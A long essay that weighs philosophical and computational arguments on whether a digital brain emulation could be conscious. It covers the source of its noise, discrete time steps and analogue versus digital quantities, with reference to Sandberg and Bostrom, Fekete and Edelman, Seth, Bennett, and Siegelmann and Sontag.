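No single processor could draw 10^15 numbers a second, so an emulation would use many generators in parallel. The easiest mistake is to start them all from the same seed. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a 1% chance of firing spontaneously in a given millisecond. If their random numbers are independent, usually 90 to 110 of them fire. If they all receive the same numbers, none fire in 99% of milliseconds, and all 10,000 fire at once in the remaining 1%.

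The average is still 100 per millisecond, and each neuron's statistics are normal. Testing one neuron, or the generator, would reveal nothing wrong, yet the network would behave as if it were having seizures. When a neuron adds up many inputs, independent noise partly cancels, but identical noise adds up in full, as systematic rounding errors do.

Less complete overlaps are harder to spot. If 100,000 processors each pick a 32-bit seed at random, there is about a 69% chance that at least two will match, because there are about five billion pairs of processors and only 4.3 billion seeds. The parts of the brain simulated on those two processors would then share a source of noise, though no nerve connects them. With 64-bit seeds, the chance falls to less than one in three billion. Another solution is to calculate each random number by scrambling together the synapse's identity, the current time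 step and a master seed. Each synapse then has its own sequence, whichever processor it is on.

Two real neurons may share noise if they share an unreliable input, so correlated noise in an emulation is not always an error. But the correlations should come from the brain's wiring, not from how a programmer divided the emulation among processors.

### Why the source of the numbers should not matter

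Sandberg and Bostrom address the objection that computers are deterministic while brains contain true randomness or free will. They accept that random events may matter biologically. Switching on some genes and the workings of a synaptic spine, the small bump on which many synapses sit, involve so few molecules that a single chance encounter can affect the outcome. They also accept that an emulation may need noise with the right strength and the right mix of slow and fast fluctuations. But they see no reason why stochastic resonance, for example, should fail with pseudorandom numbers if the sequence runs long enough before it repeats. They think it "very unlikely" that true randomness is needed, and if it were, engineers could attach a device that draws random numbers from quantum events.

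Sandberg and Bostrom make an exception for a brain whose noise contains "hidden variables", meaning that what looks random actually carries information. Any random number generator, physical or not, would then be the wrong replacement. They say there is no evidence for such variables, and put the idea in the same class as theories that base consciousness on quantum effects.

Cryptography supports their case with a more general argument. Cryptographers design some generators so that no feasible computation can distinguish their output from truly random numbers without knowing the seed. A brain emulation that someone can actually run is a feasible computation. If emulated people lost their memories when they ran on such a generator but kept them when they ran on physical noise, anyone could break the generator by using an emulated person's memory to test whether a stream of numbers was random.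 The security of these generators rests on unproved assumptions, but even if a generator is flawed, a simulated brain is unlikely to be sensitive to its hidden pattern.

This covers every difference that anyone could measure from outside in a reasonable time, including anything the emulation reports about its experience. It does not rule out a difference in experience that leaves behaviour unchanged, but someone who believes in such a difference has to say which fact about the numbers produces it, which is difficult. Suppose an engineer records the output of a quantum device today and feeds the recording to an emulation tomorrow. The numbers are as random in origin as any in nature, but during the run they are a fixed list, just like the output of a formula. If the emulation is conscious with the live device but not with the recording, its consciousness depends on when someone made a measurement,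 even though every neuron does the same thing in both runs. If the emulation is conscious with the recording too, the randomness need not occur in the brain during the run, and it is difficult to explain why a list with the same statistics generated by a formula would not work as well.

### Shores's argument for noise

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that the brain's noise is useful and has to be analogue. He is replying to Sandberg and Bostrom, who say that analogue precision is useless to the brain because noise swamps it. He cites A. F. Murray's work on learning in neural network circuits, according to which noise helps because being "wrong" lets neurons explore new connection strengths. In Shores's view, analogue noise does this better than digital noise because it varies continuously and so offers an infinite range of alternatives.

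The benefit that Shores describes comes from trying varied alternatives, which pseudorandom numbers also provide. A double-precision number between 1 and 2 can take about 4.5 quadrillion values. Analogue noise would help learning more only if a useful connection strength lay between two neighbouring values and worked noticeably better than both. Release at a real synapse varies far too much for such a tiny difference to matter. Hopkins and colleagues provide practical evidence in their description of stochastic rounding, where computed random numbers allowed an artificial network to learn with very few digits. A critic could still say that continuous noise feels different from the inside, but that objection concerns continuity rather than learning.

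Shores also suspects that the brain's kind of randomness would be hard to emulate. Neural fluctuations often resemble 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Shores follows the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot in classing 1/f noise as "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are much more common than a bell curve predicts and each event can affect others long afterwards.

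He conflates two properties here, 1/f fluctuations and extreme events. "1/f" describes the relative strength of slow and fast fluctuations, and 1/f noise can still follow a bell curve. It is also easy to compute. A program can add up several random numbers, redrawing one at every step, another at every second step, another at every fourth and so on. About 22 numbers cover timescales from a millisecond to an hour. Extreme events are also easy to generate. If u is a random number between 0 and 1, then tan(π × (u − 0.5)) has infinite variance, which meets Mandelbrot's definition of wild randomness. It is 0 when u is 0.5, about 32 when u is 0.99 and about 3,200 when u is 0.9999. A neuron's voltage can't be this wild, because the flow of ions keeps it within a range of roughly 150 mV.

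Rare events are a practical problem when simulating the brain's noise. A scientist who records a neuron for an hour may miss an event that happens once a month, and so may leave such events out of the emulation's noise. A physical noise source would not make up for the missing data, because it would have to be adjusted to the same unknown statistics.

Shores also considers how to emulate a slot machine. A copy that produced exactly the same results as the original would let people predict the original's next payout, so it would lack the unpredictability that makes a slot machine what it is. A copy with its own results would be more faithful. Shores fears that a brain copy of this second kind might gradually become a different person. That worry applies equally whether the copy uses physical noise or pseudorandom numbers. Unlike a slot machine's results, however, pseudorandom numbers are predictable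 to anyone who knows the seed.

### Creativity and states that nobody can copy

The physicist Tim Palmer has proposed that the brain's noise is a side effect of its low energy use and a source of human creativity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and signals that use so little energy are easily disturbed by heat. In his account, new ideas arise by chance during noisy, wandering thought, and the brain checks them with step-by-step reasoning.

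Computers already use this combination. In simulated annealing, a program looks for the best solution to a problem by making random changes. It keeps every improvement, but sometimes accepts a change for the worse, with probability e^(−d/T), where d is how much worse the result is and T is a "temperature" that the program slowly lowers. If d is 1, it accepts the change 37% of the time when T is 1, but only 0.7% of the time when T is 0.2. This lets the program escape mediocre solutions early on and settle on a good one later. The method works with pseudorandom numbers. Shores mentions a similar proposal by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird to make computers creative by subjecting their own programs to artificially generated random changes.

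Palmer's idea is therefore a good reason to include noise in an emulation, but a weak reason to insist that the noise be physical. Physical noise does take almost no energy to produce. If computing each random number took only a trillionth of a joule, computing 10^15 of them a second would use 1,000 watts, fifty times as much as a whole brain. Saving that energy is a reason to build noisy chips, but it has no obvious bearing on consciousness.

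Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, speculates that chaotic processes in the brain might amplify microscopic quantum states until they affect what a person decides. Under quantum mechanics, nobody can make an exact copy of such a state if it is unknown. Some of these states might go back to the beginning of the universe without anyone having measured them, so nobody could predict the decision or even give reliable odds. Ordinary quantum randomness would not provide this kind of freedom, because its odds can be calculated. A digital emulation would not have it either, because its entire state can be copied and its future calculated. That would matter if being a person or being conscious depended on such freedom.

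The theorem is well established, but the rest of Aaronson's proposal is uncertain. It requires neurons to be sensitive to such states in particular, not just to ordinary thermal jitter. Nobody has found any sign of this, so Sandberg and Bostrom's point about hidden variables applies here. Linking unpredictability to experience also requires a further argument. The pain of a burned hand does not seem to depend on whether a sufficiently well-informed observer could have predicted it. The proposal fits better with questions about free will and identity, where it matters whether there could be a second copy of the same person.

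### Chips that allow no deviation

In *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) call consciousness dynamically relevant if a system's physical states change over time differently with consciousness than without it. They compare this with a car, whose movement is affected by a heavy box in the boot but not by the colour of the seats. More precisely, consciousness is dynamically relevant if, whenever a system is conscious, a physical theory alone and the true theory of consciousness give different predictions for that system.

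They think there is a very good reason to believe that consciousness is relevant to what the brain and body do. In a typical experiment, a volunteer presses a button after consciously seeing a picture. If consciousness made no difference to the finger's movement or the brain's electrical activity, a scientist could learn nothing about it from the data.

Chip makers, however, work hard to ensure that nothing makes a processor depart from its specification. They check the design against the specification before production and test the finished chips afterwards. As a result, the processor's behaviour, described in terms of bits, matches the specification exactly. If consciousness changed a bit, this would count as a fault, and engineers would have designed the chip to prevent it.

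Consciousness could still affect a chip below the level of bits, for instance by moving a few electrons without turning any 0 into a 1. Kleiner and Ludwig exclude this by assuming that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. Suppose a program is conscious. It would also be conscious on a chip that followed ordinary physics in every detail, because the computation would be the same. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious system follows ordinary physics alone. This is a contradiction, so the program is not conscious. The argument does not depend on what the program computes, so it applies to a brain emulation with perfect arithmetic as much as to a chatbot.

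Kleiner and Ludwig's proof does not rely on determinism. They allow that consciousness might influence the brain in a completely deterministic way, and that a deterministic system might be conscious. They argue that a chip cannot be conscious because its makers have forced it to follow a formal specification in which consciousness does not appear.

Adding physical randomness would help very little. Manufacturers could verify a chip with a random component only against a set of probabilities. If a synapse releases transmitter 20% of the time, consciousness could then influence which spikes get through, as long as 20% got through in the long run. With pseudorandom numbers, the seed would determine which spikes get through, so consciousness couldn't influence even that. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that the small freedom that physical randomness allows would be enough, because they expect consciousness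 to have systematic effects. They say the same about the occasional errors that verification misses, which are mostly random.

The weak point is the step from "consciousness makes a difference" to "consciousness makes a system depart from what physics predicts". A functionalist accepts the first claim but denies the second. If seeing a picture consciously just is a certain pattern of brain activity, then that activity moves the finger, which would otherwise stay still. Physics already includes this effect, so the brain does not depart from what physics predicts. The button experiment works equally well on this view. Kleiner and Ludwig hold that physicalist theories also imply dynamical relevance, and give the example of the global neuronal workspace, a theory that ties consciousness to a network for sharing information across the brain. A brain with such a network does behave differently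 from one without it, but this compares two different brains, and the theorem needs one brain that behaves differently from what physics predicts for it.

If conscious brains depart from ordinary physics, brain emulation could reveal it, because an emulation built using only ordinary physics would behave wrongly even with a perfect scan and negligible numerical errors. If its builders instead fitted their equations to measurements of living neurons, the data would include the departures, perhaps as an unexplained pattern in when synapses release transmitter. The emulation might then reproduce them and behave just like the original person, but Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem would still imply that it was not conscious.

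## Does consciousness need continuous time?

Even an emulation that has realistic noise and negligible numerical errors, and behaves just as the original brain would have, advances in time steps. Some researchers think this alone rules out experience, however short the steps are, because they take experience to be a process without gaps.

### What happens between two steps

The most detailed version of the objection is in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012), by Tomer Fekete, a biomedical engineer, and Shimon Edelman, a psychologist (not the Edelman who worked with Izhikevich). They examine a digital computer that simulates a network of neurons and ask how much of the network's structure the computer shares.

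Their first premise is that experience consists of activity over time, so a brain frozen at one instant would not see or feel anything. On this view, experience depends on the trajectory the brain follows and how it differs from the others the brain could have followed. Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, describe a measure that Fekete built on this idea. A system that could follow any trajectory, like a screen of random static, would score zero because nothing would set one trajectory apart from another.

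They also hold that this structure must belong to the system itself, since whether something has experiences cannot depend on how an observer describes it. In a conference abstract, Edelman and Fekete repeat the principle from an earlier paper: "activity must impose structure on experience intrinsically, or not at all." They illustrate it with an example from Balduzzi and Tononi. To a photographer, a camera chip with a million light sensors has 2^1,000,000 possible states, one for each pattern of light and dark. But the sensors do not affect one another, so the chip itself is a million separate devices with two states each.

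The last premise is that a digital simulation lacks the required structure between its steps. In the earlier worked example, a neuron's voltage rose from 2 mV to 2.04 mV above rest in one step of 0.1 ms. In a living cell, the voltage would pass through every value in between, reaching 2.01 mV after about 0.025 ms. The computer fetches a number from memory, calculates the new value, stores it and moves on to other neurons, and nothing in it ever corresponds to 2.01 mV. To match the computer to the brain, an observer has to look only at the moments when a step is complete and ignore the rest of the machine's activity.

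Fekete and Edelman conclude that a computer simulation matches the network it simulates only partially at best. They argue that it must lack some essential properties of real neurons and some fundamental properties of experience. If a machine can be conscious at all, they say, it must be an analogue system that operates in continuous time and is open, meaning in constant exchange with its surroundings.

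This argument explains why gaps might matter, beyond the fact that computers have them. However, the program uses the values stored at the end of each step to calculate the next one, whether or not anyone is watching, so the moments when a step is complete are not an observer's arbitrary choice. The argument also works only if the trajectory matters at every timescale. If experience depends only on how activity changes over several milliseconds, steps of 0.1 ms trace the trajectory in more than enough detail.

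### Edelman's later theory

Dynamical Emergence Theory, which Moyal and colleagues present as a descendant of the earlier work, makes the gaps less important. It identifies experience with a system's path through macrostates, which are large groups of detailed states. The system's own dynamics keep these groups distinct. If a person cannot tell two shades of red apart, seeing either one would put their brain in the same macrostate. Moyal and colleagues argue that some division into discrete states is necessary because people can distinguish only a limited number of experiences.

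They also accept that different physical systems can have the same experience if their macrostates and transitions match, and they say that computation can happen in discrete or continuous systems. Their formal definition of a system still uses continuous time. But if the content of experience depends on macrostates, what happens within 0.1 ms matters only if it affects which macrostate comes next.

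Moyal and colleagues nevertheless exclude familiar digital computers, for a different reason. They say the states of a digital computer represent things only by convention, because engineers decide which voltages stand for which symbols. Campero and colleagues give the example of a circuit that puts out 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means 1, the circuit computes "and", but if 5 volts means 0, the same circuit computes "or".

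But the choice of labels does not change what the circuit does. Two inputs of 5 volts produce an output of 5 volts whatever anyone calls them, and an emulation's next state likewise follows from its last one without anyone interpreting it. A defender of the theory could reply that the macrostates have to show up in the chip's physical activity, where clock signals and memory traffic may hide the pattern of the simulated brain. That is a reasonable doubt about ordinary processors, but it would apply equally if their clocks ran a million times faster, so it has little to do with the length of the time steps.

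### Seth on time and life

Seth (2026) bases a similar objection on the nature of algorithms in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, in a passage Gardels quotes in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Seth writes that only the order of the steps matters for an algorithm. There could be "a microsecond or a million years" between one state and the next, and the computation would be the same. Brains, however, cannot escape physical time, because living things have to work constantly against decay. Seth adds that experience flows and does not stutter from one state to another.

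An emulation still represents duration. If one neuron fires 3 ms before another, the two spikes are 30 steps apart, and a synapse whose strength depends on that interval changes by the right amount. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth lists fine-grained timing relations as one of the functions that Turing computation may leave out. An emulation can reproduce these relations to within one step, or more precisely if it calculates spike times inside the step, but the algorithm does not specify how long each step takes in the outside world.

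Seth is right that neurons and programs differ in how they decay. A neuron without energy soon loses its voltage and dies, while a program can sit on a disk for years and then resume where it stopped. But this shows only that staying alive takes place in physical time. A conclusion about consciousness also requires the premise that consciousness depends on life, which is the central claim of biological naturalism. Seth has other arguments for that claim, and the point about time adds little to them.

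The apparent flow of experience is weaker evidence that consciousness needs continuous time, because an experience of continuity need not be continuous. Cinema audiences see smooth movement in 24 still pictures a second. An emulation that reproduced the same brain activity in discrete steps would also say that its experience flowed, so introspection cannot show that the underlying process is continuous.

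### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a computer is as continuous as a brain. Its "steps" are a simplified description of voltages that rise and fall smoothly, and current flows through the circuits the whole time. This answers the claim that consciousness needs a process without gaps in physical time, but not Fekete and Edelman's claim that the continuous activity must also have the right structure. The voltage on a wire passes through every value between 0 and 1, but those intermediate values do not correspond to anything in the simulated neuron.

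Time itself may not be continuous. Some approaches to quantum gravity suggest a smallest meaningful interval of around 10^-43 seconds. If time advances in steps that small, so does every brain, and a critic who believes brains are conscious has to accept that short enough steps don't prevent consciousness. The dispute would then be about how short the steps have to be.

Another reply is based on shortening the time step. Reducing it from 0.1 ms to a microsecond and then to a nanosecond brings the simulated activity ever closer to the continuous equations, but experience would not plausibly appear at any particular length. The critic therefore has to say that experience is absent at every length, even when the step is much shorter than any relevant event in a neuron.

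The view that consciousness needs continuous time is consistent, even if shorter steps bring a simulation ever closer to the brain. A regular polygon with 1,000 sides, drawn inside a circle with a diameter of 1, has a perimeter of 3.141587, against 3.141593 for the circle. Adding sides brings the perimeter as close as anyone likes, but every side is still straight. Experience might be like the perimeter, which a polygon can nearly match, or like the curvature, which no polygon has. But anything about continuous time that affected what a brain does would show up in the simulation as the steps got shorter. If experience is like the curvature, then what the steps leave out makes no difference to anything the person says or does, including what the person says about experience.

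Chalmers's principle that experience depends only on causal organization gives a more general reply, because a system running at a tenth of the speed has the same organization. His thought experiment with the silicon circuit also applies to time steps. The circuit could be digital and update every microsecond, and the person would still notice nothing when the switch passed control to it, as long as its signals reached the neighbouring neurons on time.

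The thought experiment does not directly support the claim about speed, because a slow circuit would send its signals too late, disturb the rest of the brain and change the person's behaviour. Extending the argument to slow emulations requires assuming that slowing the whole brain and its surroundings together makes no difference to consciousness, which is the point in dispute. Seth also reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that such replacement arguments assume what they are meant to prove. If experience does depend on the material, it could change without the person experiencing the change.

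### Does perception come in steps?

An objection based on the flow of human experience would be much weaker if that experience were a series of separate moments. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* mentions fourth-century Buddhist thinkers who divided mental life into moments. Psychologists revived the idea in the twentieth century, and recordings of brain rhythms have made it popular again. According to *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition*, the proposed moments typically last about 100 to 200 ms.

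Some of the evidence comes from visual illusions such as the flash-lag effect, in which people see a moving object as already past a flash that appears right beside it. In 2018, *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences* explained this with a model in which vision divides its input into moments of 100 to 150 ms and registers only a moving object's position at the end of each moment. A flash comes, on average, halfway through a moment, so the object should appear 50 to 75 ms ahead of it. For an object crossing 10 degrees of the visual field per second, that is a lead of 0.5 to 0.75 degrees. The same model explains why an object that suddenly appears in motion seems to start further along its path than it did.

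People do not experience a series of stills. If the brain pooled everything it received in 100 ms, an object moving at 10 degrees per second would leave a smear one degree long, yet people usually see moving things clearly. In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) try to explain both the illusions and the clarity with a two-stage model. In the first stage, the brain analyses colour, shape and movement unconsciously, almost continuously and at fine time resolution. In the second, once that analysis is finished, the results become conscious all at once. The conscious percept includes duration as a label, much as it includes colour, so it can represent something as lasting 80 ms without itself lasting 80 ms.

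Fekete and three colleagues criticized this model in a 2018 paper, *In the interest of saving time*. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog replied in *Building perception block by block* (2019). Much of the dispute concerns apparent motion. If a dot flashes on the left and another flashes on the right shortly afterwards, people see one dot move across. The brain has no information about the direction of movement until the second dot appears, so the experience of movement must come after that.

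Fekete and colleagues proposed that perception could still be continuous if it drew on a sliding window, a short stretch of recent input that constantly moves forward. Doerig and colleagues say that a simple sliding window cannot explain the illusion. Before the second flash, the window contains only a stationary dot, and afterwards it contains two dots in different places but no movement between them. The brain must process the input further, and in the two-stage model it does this before anything becomes conscious.

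The 2018 critique also appealed to supervenience, the principle that experience cannot change unless something in the brain changes. Doerig and colleagues dispute that argument too, because the principle allows some brain changes to leave experience unchanged. A brain could therefore vary smoothly while experience changed only now and then, just as water can warm smoothly and then suddenly boil.

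Psychologists have not settled the question. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* cites a survey by VanRullen and Koch that found no definite answer, and White's comment that it is unclear what evidence would demonstrate discrete frames. It also cites Tee, who argues from information theory that researchers should now ask how fine the steps are rather than whether they exist.

### Why discrete percepts would not settle the matter

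Even if conscious percepts come one at a time, the process that produces them might have to be continuous. In Herzog's model, separate percepts arise from an almost continuous analysis. Fekete and Edelman could accept this model and still say that a digital computer lacks the continuous part. A percept of 100 ms would also span 1,000 steps of 0.1 ms, so we can infer very little about what happens within a single step from evidence about percepts.

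The opposite inference also fails. In *On the Continuity of Mind*, Spivey and Dale (2004) argue that the mind moves gradually between states and spends most of its time between the states we have names for. In their example, someone in a pub glimpses a face that might be Ken's or Kevin's. The person's neurons settle gradually towards one answer but never quite reach a pure state of "I see Ken". They add that neurons do not update in step with a single clock.

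This is a good argument against models of the mind that jump from one symbol to the next. A brain emulation is different because it can pass through a thousand intermediate states while it works out whether the face is Ken's. Spivey and Dale illustrate their own account with a curve calculated by a settling algorithm. An emulation usually has a common clock, which the brain lacks, but the clock has almost no effect on the activity if its steps are short compared with the events in a neuron.

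### Pausing and slowing

Campero and colleagues quote questions from the philosopher Derek Shiller about the role of physical time. If someone pauses a computation in the middle of an experience and resumes it 1,000 years later, does the experience last for 1,000 years, or does the subject feel nothing in that time? And if the computer's clock ticks once every 1,000 years, does experience come and go with the ticks?

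An emulation that resumes from a saved state has the same voltages, memories and next step as it would have had without the pause. If it was paused mid-sentence, it would finish the sentence and report no gap. Functionalists would most naturally say that the emulation experiences nothing during the pause, but that its experience still feels unbroken to the emulation. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients can recover. This suggests that the activity can stop and restart without the brain losing its capacity for consciousness. But patients lose consciousness gradually as they are cooled, so these cases cannot show what would happen to an experience that stopped halfway through.

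Dynamical Emergence Theory makes the same problem more exact. Moyal and colleagues say that a description of an experience should include how long the system stays in each macrostate, because seeing a red dot for 500 ms differs from seeing it for 600 ms. Suppose an emulation is paused for a thousand years while it sees the dot. If an outside clock determines how long the experience lasts, the emulation sees red for a thousand years. The pause adds nothing if duration depends on the number of simulated steps, and only this answer fits what the emulation would remember and report.

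Slowing a simulation amounts to adding a pause after every step. If each 0.1 ms step takes a second to compute, one simulated second takes nearly three hours, and a 100 ms percept takes about 17 minutes. With one step every thousand years, that percept would take a million years. The intuition that such a machine feels nothing may just reflect how poorly people imagine very slow processes. Anyone who thinks a fast emulation is conscious but a slow one isn't also has to say which speed makes the difference, and why.

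Speed matters when an emulation interacts with the real world. One that ran 10,000 times too slowly could not catch a ball or hold a conversation, and its input would arrive too fast for it to understand. Campero and colleagues cite work on real-time computing by O'Ritchie and Klein, who treat correct timing as part of the task. A functionalist can accept this by adding timing to the definition of the right computation. An emulation slowed along with its virtual world would keep the right relative timing between events, so it would fail only if the definition specified timing in actual seconds.

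### One neuron at a time

Pausing leaves the whole simulated brain in one state, but ordinary computers also spread the work of a single step over time. If a machine with a million processors simulated 86 billion neurons, each processor would update 86,000 neurons in turn. The activity that makes up one moment of experience in a brain would therefore be spread over many moments in the machine.

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, asks whether the ingredients of an experience must all occur at the same instant. Suppose that an experience of a red ball needs one ingredient for "red" and another for "round". If the two occur together at some instant within a short window, then both occur in that window. But both can also occur in the window without overlapping, if "red" ends before "round" begins. Under what Bennett calls StrongSync, all the ingredients must occur together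 at some instant, while under WeakSync they need only occur within the same window.

Bennett then defines a machine's concurrency capacity as the largest number of its parts that can contribute at the same instant. Under StrongSync, a machine cannot have an experience that needs more simultaneous contributors than its capacity. A strictly sequential machine has a capacity of 1, so it could not have any experience that needs two or more. This argument does not depend on the length of the time step, and Bennett's own model of time is a series of discrete steps.

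As evidence for StrongSync, Bennett cites studies in which people were briefly shown a picture. Local activity in the cortex was similar whether or not they consciously saw it, but distant areas shared a fast rhythm when they did. He also cites the finding that in dreamless sleep, the response to a magnetic pulse stays local instead of spreading through the cortex. He says these findings make WeakSync less plausible but do not prove StrongSync.

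They may not even favour it for emulations. An accurate emulation would reproduce the shared rhythm in simulated time, with spikes from distant areas falling in the same time steps. In a brain, simulated time and physical time cannot differ, so studies of brains cannot show which of the two consciousness depends on.

Computer memory also makes the argument harder to apply to emulations. Bennett proves that if each ingredient, once present, lasts until the end of the window, then all of them are present together at some instant. Voltages stored in memory meet this condition. After the processor updates the first neuron, the new voltage stays in memory while the processor updates the others, so all the new voltages exist together at the end of the step. The emulation violates StrongSync only if an ingredient must be active, not merely stored. Bennett's model of contributors does require activity,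 but he gives no separate argument that a stored voltage contributes nothing. He also concedes that real machines are not perfectly sequential at the physical level, so someone has to decide at what scale to count the contributors.

Other critics of ordinary processors care more about causes than about simultaneity. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the view that consciousness needs physical parts that act directly on one another. In a standard computer, memory and processing are separate, so every influence of one simulated neuron on another must pass through the same narrow channel. Campero and colleagues explain that a simulated network also scores low on integrated information theory, which measures how far a system's parts form a single causal whole, because the network's connections exist only through components such as a serial processor. But the theory does not require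 continuous time. Moyal and colleagues point out that its founders first worked it out for networks of logic gates that change in discrete steps.

The machine a critic would prefer therefore depends on their objection. Chips that keep memory and processing together, such as the Loihi 2 chips that ran the fly brain model, partly meet the demands for simultaneous activity and direct causes. But Loihi 2 still advances the model in steps, so it would not satisfy Fekete and Edelman, whose argument requires an analogue device that runs without steps.

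## Does consciousness need continuously varying quantities?

Values can vary continuously even if time does not. A network might update once per millisecond and still hold every voltage to infinitely many decimal places, which no digital computer can do. Someone who accepts time steps can therefore still object to rounding. They might think that exact values give brains abilities that digital machines lack, or that continuously varying quantities are part of what experience is, regardless of what they allow a brain to do. These claims need separate treatment because evidence about what brains can compute bears mainly on the first.

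### What a network could do with exact numbers

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied artificial neural networks of fixed size that update in steps. They found that a network's abilities depend on which numbers it may use as connection strengths, or weights. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) gives the results:

| Weights | What the network can do |
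|---|---|
| Whole numbers | As much as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states |
| Fractions | Anything a Turing machine can do, which is an idealized computer with unlimited memory |
| Any real numbers | Some tasks that no Turing machine can do |

A finite automaton can check whether a string of digits contains an even number of 1s, because it only has to store "even" or "odd", but it cannot check whether the brackets match in expressions of any length, because that requires counting without limit. A network with fractional weights can do this by storing an unlimited memory in the digits of a single neuron's activity.

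One way to do this is to write a list of bits in base 4, with the digit 3 for each 1 and the digit 1 for each 0. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes

q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

To read the first bit, a neuron calculates 4q − 2, replacing any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Here 4q − 2 is 1.4375, so the bit is 1. Other neurons then calculate 4q − 2 × (the bit) − 1, which is 0.4375. This encodes the remaining bits, 0 then 1, so the network can read the next bit the same way.

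If a neural network's weight can be any real number, its digits can encode an endless list with no pattern. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. But the digits of some real number record the correct answer for program 1, program 2 and so on. A network with that number as a weight could find the answer for any program by reading far enough along the digits.

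Siegelmann and Sontag then proposed that no reasonable analogue device could do more than such a network, according to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023). If brains were networks of this kind, a digital emulation might be unable to do everything they do, however many digits it used.

The answers are already in the weight, though, so the network doesn't work any of them out. The theory does not explain how they got into the weight. A brain could easily acquire an uncomputable weight by chance, since almost all real numbers are uncomputable, but random digits would not be a list of correct answers.

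### Why noise removes the advantage

Each step of reading the list multiplies the stored number, and any error in it, by 4. An error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten steps. To read 1,000 bits, the network would need a weight accurate to about 600 decimal places. At a real synapse, where the response to a single packet of transmitter typically varies by 20% or more, this code could hardly store one bit.

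A cleverer code would not solve the problem. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen considered any network whose values stay within fixed limits and shift slightly at random after each step. They required its probability of answering yes-or-no questions correctly to exceed one half by a fixed margin, for example to be at least 60%. They proved that even the smallest amount of such noise reduces the network to a finite automaton, whatever its weights and however long it runs.

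Noise turns each exact state into a spread of possible states. If two spreads overlap almost completely, they lead to almost the same probabilities for every later answer, so the network cannot use the difference between them. Within fixed limits, only a finite number of spreads differ enough for the network to use. The theorem also covers networks of noisy spiking neurons and systems that mix continuous values with on-off states.

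The number of states may be enormous, so the result does not make brains simple. But every real computer has finite memory and is a finite automaton too, so the result removes the supposed difference in kind between what a brain can compute and what a large enough digital machine can.

Some kinds of noise limit analogue networks even further. Maass and Sontag showed that with noise that follows a bell curve, an analogue network cannot reliably tell whether a string began with a 0 if the string can be arbitrarily long, because the noise always has some chance of erasing the memory of the first digit. If the chance of flipping a stored bit were one in a million per step, the network would still be right 91% of the time after 100,000 steps, but only 57% of the time after a million.

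Some philosophers have argued that thought is too subtle for ordinary computation and that brains are continuous systems with greater computational power. The theorems do not rule out such systems in a world without noise. But noise is everywhere in the brain, so anyone who makes this claim has to explain how neurons could keep exact values despite it. *On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* points out that artificial analogue hardware has the same problem.

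In *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, Eliasmith (2000) uses noise to argue that the brain is digital at the level that explains thought. He defines a system as discrete only relative to a chosen step in time or value, because the same quantity can be discrete at one scale and continuous at another. For example, electric charge comes in fixed units, but neuroscientists treat it as continuous when they describe a neuron.

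Eliasmith takes spike timing more seriously than any other evidence for continuity. A neuron either fires or does not, but the gap between two spikes can be any length. Noise limits how much information a gap can carry. If noise shifts spikes by about a millisecond, a receiving neuron can distinguish only about 100 gaps between 0 and 100 ms, and a computer can store any of them in 7 bits.

This is a good reason to think that a digital description can capture all the information that the gaps between spikes carry to other neurons. It is a weaker reason to call the brain itself digital, because noise makes the gaps less precise but does not restrict them to whole numbers of milliseconds.

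### Waves that no program can calculate

A different mathematical result seems to support the critics. A number is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave that obeys an ordinary wave equation can start in a computable state and evolve into one that is not computable. Campero and colleagues cite this result in support of the objection that consciousness needs analogue processing.

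The uncomputability can arise when waves come together from all sides. The height of the wave where they meet depends on the slope of the original wave as well as its height, and a computable curve can have an uncomputable slope. A wiggle one thousandth of a unit high and one thousandth wide is about as steep as one a millionth high and a millionth wide. So a program that calculates the curve's height to the nearest thousandth can miss wiggles that strongly affect the result. If the curve has ever finer wiggles in the right arrangement, no program can determine when it has checked enough of them.

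The result refutes a common assumption in arguments for emulation, that because physics follows equations, a computer can solve them as accurately as anyone likes. But it depends on a starting wave with infinitely fine detail. If the wave is smooth enough, its future is computable. Voltage along a neuron's branch spreads more like heat than like a wave in open space, so fine wiggles flatten out instead of coming together. The branch is also made of molecules, and below their size there is no smooth curve for the equation to describe.

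Even if a brain produced an uncomputable voltage, the rest of the brain would have to detect an unlimited number of its digits to gain any advantage from it. Campero and colleagues say it is not yet known whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot, or whether consciousness would need it if they did.

### Could the quantities themselves be felt?

None of this affects the view that experience is made of physical quantities. Arvan and Maley give the most detailed argument for such a view in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*. They call a representation analogue if a larger quantity in the representation stands for a larger quantity in the thing represented. For example, the column of mercury in an old thermometer gets taller as the temperature rises. A digital thermometer isn't analogue in this sense, because the numeral "73" is no bigger on the display than "72".

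Brains seem to use analogue representation. As a light gets brighter, some neurons in the visual system fire faster, and the person's experience gets brighter. Arvan and Maley take this match between stimulus, brain activity and experience as evidence, though not proof, that consciousness is analogue too.

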